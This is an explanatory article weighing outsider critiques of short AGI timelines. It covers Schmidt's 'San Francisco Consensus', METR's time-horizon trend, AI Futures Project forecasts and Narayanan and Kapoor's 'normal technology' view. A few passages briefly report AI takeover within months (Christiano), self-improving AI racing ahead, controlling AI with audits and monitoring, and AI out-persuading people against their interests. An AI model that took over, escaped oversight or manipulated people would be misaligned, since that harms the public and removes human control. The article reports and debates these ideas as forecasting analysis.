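# Outsider critiques of short AGI timelines as a Silicon Valley belief

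## Short AGI timelines and the charge that they are a local belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. Many people at the leading AI companies in San Francisco, and among the researchers, investors and forecasters around them, have short timelines, meaning they expect AGI within a few years, by roughly 2030. Some expect even more capable AI before then. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* now give dates between September 2027 and September 2028 for AI that beats top human experts, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

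Economists, academic computer scientists, national security analysts and European commentators have criticized short AGI timelines in two ways that readers often confuse. Some only doubt the dates, while others make a parochialism charge, claiming that short timelines reflect a local social and business setting more than the evidence.

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011 and partly shares the belief, gave it its best-known name, the San Francisco Consensus. He described it in an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of advanced AI. Schmidt wrote that most of those who lead AI development agree on at least three premises, although public quarrels between "doomers" and "accelerationists" make the field look divided from outside. The premises, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), are that ever-larger models can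 continue to produce rapid progress, that time is short, with many now expecting superintelligence within two to five years, and that the benefits to humanity will be vast.

The name "San Francisco Consensus" started as something of a joke. In April 2025, Schmidt spoke to 600 people at a technology policy conference in Washington, according to Compact. He said he used the name because everyone who believes this is in San Francisco, and "it may be in the water" (*Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, transcript). Three months later, in Paris, he said that the people he works with in San Francisco "have all basically convinced themselves" that the whole world will change within a few years. *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) reports that he also told the Paris audience that he calls it a consensus because its members agree, and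 that their agreement does not make it true.

In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt likens the belief in short AGI timelines to the postwar Keynesian consensus and the free-market Washington Consensus, each of which mixed observable truth with ideological commitment. He recalls that many people in Silicon Valley were far too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s. He also says that Europeans tend to be more sceptical about the pace of AI progress, and that China has concentrated on practical uses of AI more than on AGI.

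Schmidt has mostly differed from the San Francisco consensus by a factor of two, so none of this makes him an outsider. In the summer of 2025, his San Francisco colleagues said about three years and his own estimate was about six, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a page by the Paris organiser RAISE Summit. That December, at Harvard, he said that the San Francisco people would say two years until AI learns on its own, and that he would "double that to four years, which is really soon", as The Sociable quotes him. A critic who cites his joke about the water as a confession should also cite these estimates.

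### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI differ enough to move a forecast by years, so comparing dates alone doesn't show whether two forecasters agree. In the April 2025 talk, Schmidt described a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, which is a far higher bar than "about as well as skilled humans". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose forecast Wladawsky-Berger also quotes, means a system with all human cognitive capabilities.

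Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Fortune (2025) gives alongside Schmidt's, intelligence "beyond the sum of all humans". Schmidt's definition is stronger because a system could outdo every individual expert and still fall short of all of them working together. In Paris, Schmidt offered a third test, whether a machine can prove something we can know to be true, using a proof that no human can follow.

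The shortest timelines rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI does that research faster. Schmidt explained it with an example in March 2026, in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribes. In his example, a company employs a thousand excellent AI researchers, then switches on an AI agent that can do their job. Agents need no housing or pay, so electricity limits how many the company can run, and it might run a million. AI research also has clear tests of whether a new system is better than the last, so the agents can measure their progress. Progress, already fast, then accelerates sharply. Schmidt said people in San Francisco expect this within two to three years.

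The step from a million agents to a sharp upward turn is the contested one, since a million extra researchers might have to wait for the same computers. But the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, describes a widespread expectation of such a "fast takeoff" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

Schmidt himself has used the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In April 2025 he applied it to computers writing 10 to 20 percent of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure he attributed to the research groups. Eight months later he told a Harvard audience that recursive self-improvement "is not true today", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In March 2026 he said that it was not happening yet and that the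 science for it did not exist. Mark's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) quoted him at the end of November 2026 as saying that it is happening now, though the post is little more than a headline and two links. He may well have changed his mind because the facts changed. Speakers may also be using the term for two different things, a tool that helps researchers and a loop that needs none.

### Three forecasts under one name

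Much of the argument between insiders and outsiders comes from confusing three dates: when a capability exists, when people and organisations widely use it, and when the economy changes as a result. Schmidt's reports of what people in San Francisco believe show how easy it is to confuse them.

| When he spoke | What San Francisco expects, by his account | How soon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
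| April 2025 | AGI | three to five years | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | within six years | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| July 2025 | The entire world changes | two to six years, three on average | Sadki |
| December 2025 (essay) | Superintelligence | two to five years | Wladawsky-Berger |
| December 2025 (Harvard) | Recursive self-improvement | two years | The Sociable |
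| March 2026 | Superintelligence, by way of self-improvement | two to three years | The Singju Post |

The rows give nearly the same number of years for different events. Most concern what a machine in a data centre can do, though the July 2025 row concerns the rest of society.

If a company finished a model in 2028 that planned cancer treatment better than any oncologist, the first date would be 2028. Hospitals would still have to test the model, pay for it, connect it to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, so the second date might fall several years later. The third would come later still, because cancer care is a small part of national output and the gains would arrive hospital by hospital. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion, and the diffusion lag is the time between a capability and its wide economic effect.

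So a person can accept AGI in 2028 and still expect a fairly ordinary 2030. Economic transformation could also come before AGI. The Digitalist Papers uses the term "transformative AI" instead, defined partly as AI that causes an economic transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution in much less time. Wladawsky-Berger notes a growing view in policy circles that AI could have an impact of that size without ever fully reaching human-level cognition.

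Some forecasts combine two events that could happen at different times. In April 2025 Schmidt said the industry believed that AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human programmers within a year. That would require AI to be able to write the code, and employers to hand over the work and let people go. By March 2026 he was instead saying that programmers would become directors of a programming system and that the very best of them would become more valuable.

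### Four forms of the charge

People who call short timelines parochial can mean at least four things, and evidence that answers one of them may leave the others untouched.

One critique concerns who lives in San Francisco. A physicist who thinks AGI is five years off may quit and move to California to work on it, while an equally good physicist who thinks it is fifty years off stays in Lyon. Anyone who later polls AI engineers in San Francisco will find something close to agreement, mostly because of who moved there. Living among people who agree then reinforces the belief. Dan Wang, a writer on China and technology who moved from Yale to Stanford in 2025, reports in *2025 letter* that AI now "dictates everything in San Francisco" and ranks the city with Beijing as the most insular he has lived in. The Digitalist Papers editors complain, more mildly, that debates about the future of AI tend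 to happen among like-minded people. Schmidt came close to conceding the point in March 2026, when he said that everyone in San Francisco believes in the consensus and then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway".

Local habits of argument may add to this. A portrait of the city in American Affairs describes strong norms of reasoning from first principles instead of deferring to consensus, and of following an argument even when its conclusions sound like science fiction. An insider would call these norms a virtue, and they are one when something unprecedented is under way, but they also remove a check that stops most people from believing strange things. Opinion in the city is divided, though. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, reports on many factions within its AI scene, and Schmidt's essay grants that some leading thinkers there do not believe today's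 language models lead to AGI at all.

Critics also charge that people who promote short timelines profit from the belief. Schmidt is again an example. In March 2026 he warned that the United States would be short of 92 gigawatts of power by 2030, about sixty nuclear plants' worth, and mentioned that he had started a data-centre company with friends. He may be right about the shortage, but he has a reason to want others to agree. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, quoted by Mind Matters, goes much further. He likens AGI to a conspiracy theory and says that it props up the profits of some of the world's most valuable companies. The sums are large. The Digitalist Papers editors put the cost of the whole Apollo programme at about $180 billion in today's money, which is roughly one year of private American investment in AI.

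This version of the charge does not require anyone to lie. People find it easier to believe what pays them, and a founder who sincerely expects AGI raises money more easily than one who merely says so. But a company's spending is a poor guide to what it believes. Schmidt said in Paris that most executives in the industry expect overcapacity within two or three years and that each expects the others to take the losses. A company in that position might still build because it fears losing its place. By October 2026, Schmidt could point to customers as well as investors. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) reports his argument that AI is not a bubble because Anthropic's revenue was growing at twice Google's record pace.

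A more technical complaint is that believers generalise from software, the field they know best and the one where AI works best. Schmidt describes a start-up programmer who writes down what he wants and a test for the result, then starts the system at seven in the evening and leaves it running. The program is finished by four in the morning, and Schmidt reckons the same job would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. He says this works because programming languages are small compared with human ones, plenty of example code exists, the objective is clear, and the system needs nothing else except electricity. Very little of that holds for running a school or settling a strike, where nobody can write the test beforehand and an attempt takes months.

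Schmidt also suggests that the builders' conviction comes partly from watching a machine overtake their own skill. He recalls thinking, "My God, I'm over." That experience gives them more direct evidence than most outsiders have, but it is less clear what the evidence shows about other kinds of work. Schmidt himself says that hardware takes longer than software, and robots longer than purely digital systems.

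The last complaint is that technologists know little about how other institutions change. In Paris, Schmidt imagined building a house with AI agents. One finds the land, one works out the rules, another designs the building and picks the contractor, and a final one sues the contractor if the house doesn't work. He said this workflow was true of every business and every government. A critic would say it leaves out the delays that other institutions impose. The planning office grants permission only when its committee meets, and the neighbours may object. An agent can draft a lawsuit in seconds but must still wait for a court date, and the wait will probably grow if many people use agents to sue.

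The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, describe tech leaders as treating AI as a solvent for the "dross and cruft of human institutions". Oreskovic (2026) gives a smaller example of this attitude in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, where most people's reluctance to have holes drilled in their skulls for a brain implant is known in Silicon Valley as a "barrier to adoption".

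The complaints about social circles and money are about the people who believe in short timelines, and could be correct even if AGI arrives when they expect. Whether a belief's origin counts against it at all is a separate question. Figures on how AI performs and spreads outside programming can count for or against the complaints about software and institutions, because those are claims about the world.

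### Who the critics are

Insiders have begun to make their case to outsiders in person. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. When he published the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

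Critics of short timelines come from several directions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" that may transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Economists ask how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much of their work it can do profitably, and they can reach a modest answer without any claim about San Francisco's culture. Newport, an academic computer scientist, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that scaling up language models will not be enough. In the same passage he also charges that the belief is a local one, dismissing recursive self-improvement as a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

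National security analysts object to planning American strategy around a race to AGI, and Schmidt partly joined them in an August 2025 op-ed with Selina Xu. Farrell discusses that op-ed in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. He doubts that AGI is near and describes how the belief in short timelines spread from Silicon Valley to Washington officials, who based chip policy on it. European critics make the charge most bluntly, calling AGI American marketing.

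## The case for short timelines as its holders make it

People who expect AGI soon argue mainly from a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been doubling every few months. If that continues, AI systems will soon be able to do most of the work of AI research, and recursive self-improvement would then speed up progress further. Anyone with the data can check the trend, inside or outside Silicon Valley, but the later steps need more judgement.

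### How METR measures the trend

The measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

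P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed four times in five on tasks of just under seven hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The horizon also averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

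In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on an easier set of tasks in March 2025.

METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. Since May it had been warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described the problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those took humans instead of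 measuring it.

The November update also included work that a computer cannot easily mark. Models are improving at this work, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

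METR publishes its code and much of its data, so others can rerun its analysis. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) did so in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The same check found the horizons much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains unresolved whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could bias the doubling time too.

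Equal multiples of human time are also not equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive. It affects the recent part less, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside the two-to-thirty-minute range, which the best models passed long ago.

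### Extending the line

Going from 27 hours to T hours takes log₂(T/27) doublings, which is about 2.65 for a working month of 170 hours and about 6.2 for a working year of 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, horizons would reach a working month in under ten months and a working year in a little over 22. Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so the table also gives the dates for a slower pace of seven months per doubling.

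| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 hours (a working month) | 2.65 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.21 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

Under exponential growth, an error in the starting point has little effect on the projected dates. If the 27-hour starting point were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by only about four months. Holders of short timelines therefore don't worry much about the wide error ranges on individual models. The doubling time affects the dates far more, and it could get shorter or longer.

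The calculation is meaningful only if the trend continues. METR sees no sign of it slowing, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be. The recent speed-up may also depend on the kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

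The argument also requires a year-long task to be a real extension of a day-long one. METR counts only work that nobody could trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But to measure a 2,000-hour task directly, somebody would have to spend a year on it. The argument also requires that succeeding half the time is good enough. That may be fine for a program with a reliable test, since the company can discard failures and run the agent again, but it is much worse for a year-long drug trial.

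The biggest assumption, which METR itself doubts, is that METR's tasks resemble real jobs. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

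Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs on work inside the two companies. He extrapolated METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. This was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

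If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, closing a gap that large would take only about two years. Naam's more damaging point is that they seem to grow more slowly. OpenAI's internal horizon rose far less between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But that is only four months of data from one company, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

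### From long tasks to automated research

The best-known forecasters of short timelines are the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American company uses each generation of its AI to help build the next until the systems far outclass its staff. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

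The AI Futures Project used to rely on METR's trend to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for reaching this point from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the forecasters had grown unhappy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. So the people best known for extrapolating METR's chart don't think that a time horizon of a month or a year marks any particular event. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the speed-up,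 so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how fast the result doubles. On this measure, engineers who work at 1.5 times their normal speed would reach 2 times after one doubling, 3 times after two, and 5 times after three.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with most of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human research team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50 percent chance of this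 happening before 2029.

They reached the new dates by several routes.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
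| Extend the growth in speed-up gained per point of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because several use the same evidence and much of it comes from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the evidence it found most informative is redacted. The project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. The model may have been too cautious, or the estimate may be too high. The forecasters mostly concluded that the model was too cautious, though they published quickly and warned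 of possible errors.

### What happens after that

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, distinguishes automating AI research from an explosion in capability, which automation alone would not produce. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces still better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if each trip round the loop adds enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

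Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before. The second takes about eight months, the third about six, and the whole series would take less than 40 months, however many improvements it included. In practice, some physical limit would eventually end the series. If each improvement instead took 10 percent longer than the last, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. Davidson has become much more confident that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, partly because experiments still need computers.

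The AI Futures Project expects the loop to be strong. Its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They call such AI "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" and say it could automate all white-collar work.

Two founders of Google DeepMind gave somewhat longer forecasts. Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, a provisional figure reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, a much lower bar than beating the top experts. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which means late 2028 or 2029. He requires the full set of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for them by asking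 whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The two forecasts are compatible because Hassabis's definition is more demanding.

Others moved in the same direction that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano, like the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause, which fits poorly with the idea that everyone who promotes short timelines is trying to sell something.

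### Why past technologies may be a poor guide

None of this shows that the world outside the AI companies would change quickly, but many holders of short timelines think it would because AI, unlike earlier technologies, could do the work of adopting it. To use electric motors, a factory owner had to find engineers who understood them, rebuild the production line and teach the workers. An AI agent that could do office work could read a firm's manuals, write the software to connect itself to the old databases, test the result and answer the staff's questions.

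If AI could do all white-collar work, it could almost by definition do much of the work of its own adoption, which consultants, lawyers and IT departments do now. It could also help write the safety case for a regulator or redesign a product that customers disliked.

The other difference is that a model can be copied. A hospital that wants ten more oncologists has to find people who have each trained for more than a decade, but a company with a model that could do the same work could start ten more copies as soon as it had the chips and electricity. If the company improved the model, every hospital using it could have the improvement the same day.

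METR's comparison with a new hire suggests that the argument is weakest on knowledge specific to each organisation. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of staff, and an agent would have to get it from them. A copy that had learned how one hospital actually handles referrals would know little about how the next one does. It would also need permission to see the records. Believers can answer that slow organisations don't all have to adopt AI, because new firms built around it could take their customers. That would be easier in software than in medicine, where a new hospital still needs a building and a licence.

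## The view that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people must turn each technical advance into products, learn to use those products, and then rebuild their organisations around them.

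Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in this sense, so Narayanan and Kapoor are not claiming that AI is minor. They also don't think that progress has stalled. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which they found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should affect support for their view. This makes it hard to test their view with the evidence insiders find most convincing, such as METR's chart. Figures on how people use AI, and what changes as a result, are a better test.

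Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt the timelines for economic and social change, and their argument doesn't depend on any claim about Silicon Valley. They remarked in the guide that people could consider them sceptics only "in the Silicon Valley bubble", but they were commenting on how people had read the essay.

### Four stages, and one hospital tool

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their model from the classic theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. In early adoption, people learn to use the products, and in adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. One of the essay's examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, shows what can go wrong between inventing a method and changing how a hospital works.

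Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to catch early. The invention behind the sepsis tool was machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past records. Narayanan and Kapoor think invention is slower than the number of AI papers suggests, because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

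Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, developed a model to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Epic had trained the model partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that wasn't available when a hospital needed a prediction. The model was therefore partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

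Even if Epic had fixed the flaw and sent every hospital the new version overnight, doctors and nurses would still have to learn when to trust an alert and when to overrule it. This adoption stage takes about as long as changing habits does. Adaptation would be slower still. An accurate alert at three in the morning helps only if someone on duty can act on it, so the hospital might have to change its staffing and its rules on who may order antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor compare adaptation to the electrification of factories, which brought large gains only after owners redesigned the whole building.

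Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, applies the same stages to software and gives a way to measure each.

| Stage | Example in software | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability |
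| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

The stages also feed back into each other, because developers improve a product by watching people use it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took more than two decades because companies could only move the cars to harder conditions once they were safe enough in easier ones.

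The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues dispute this example in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a summer 2025 reply to the essay. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They argue that self-driving cars took two decades because AI needed far more examples than a person does, and that future AI may need fewer. This is a good answer where learning is the obstacle, but a weaker one for drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients however quickly an AI learns from the results.

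### Why benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness

Benchmarks measure only the first stage in the table. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law. The exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing requires strategic judgements on which good lawyers disagree. The tasks that would change the profession most are thus the hardest to score, so a field that relies on scores will overestimate its practical effect. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, because the test may not measure what people think it measures.

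Some forecasts also rely too heavily on exam performance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather test AI by building a product and watching professionals use it. When they wrote in 2025, such studies generally found that the benefits were modest and that AI helped people more often than it replaced them.

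Narayanan returned to the problem in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, where he asked what it means for an AI agent to be 70 percent accurate. The agent might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody would have to check everything it did. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. METR's results for GPT-5 were a mixture of the two.

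Narayanan's team then measured reliability separately, using 10 to 12 metrics that covered consistency, robustness to small changes, whether an agent could tell it had failed, and how much damage its failures did. Among models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or suited to high-stakes work, but can combine only two of the three. He hopes reliability will keep improving, and his argument does not rule out a sudden improvement.

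### Who sets the pace in dangerous work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or a parent would mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind modern chatbots. They attribute this largely to safety, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Regulators often enforce such caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

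Alexander and colleagues reply that this list covers only the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it could use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander, who is a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, regularly uses language models to check treatment plans for problems. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

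Narayanan and Kapoor answered with a survey by the American Medical Association. A majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before. The 12 percent figure is so far from the one they were answering that the two surveys must have reached different doctors or asked different questions, and both surveys are now old.

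Alexander's point is strongest for early adoption, because general-purpose chatbots let individuals bypass their institutions, which older medical software didn't. Individual use does much less to speed up adaptation. A doctor who privately checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may well make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has the same staff, rules and waiting list.

### Intelligence and power

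In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, common among people who expect superintelligence, that AI will climb past humans on a single scale of intelligence, as humans did past other animals. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. A modern surgeon has much the same brain as a Stone Age healer but far more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and trained people who use AI.

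Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI alone to far outperform people at relatively few tasks, such as chess, which rewards very fast calculation. They think most important work is unlike chess, and that people already do much of it nearly as well as possible because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. If so, ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access could keep AI under control, and a growing share of human jobs would consist of supervising it.

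Alexander and colleagues answer that a vague concept can still be useful in extreme cases. Nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. They also see no reason why today's best humans should be at the limit of what is possible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different objection, that comparing AI with a person who uses AI counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the person. The post recalls that after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted human-computer chess teams and argued for years that they beat the strongest computers playing alone. By about 2013, the human partner had become useless. Speed also doesn't explain every case in which AI outperforms people. Humans had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy in predicting protein structures before Google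 DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

The chess story suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is a real test, because it shows how they could be wrong. In any field, the person might eventually add nothing. They expect this not to happen in two fields, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

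The post treats both predictions as already failing. It cites Forecasting Research Institute projections that language models would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. Neither result quite tests either prediction, because matching the best forecasters is not the same as outperforming them, and people who change their minds in a debate lose nothing by doing so. But the trend in forecasting clearly went against Narayanan and Kapoor.

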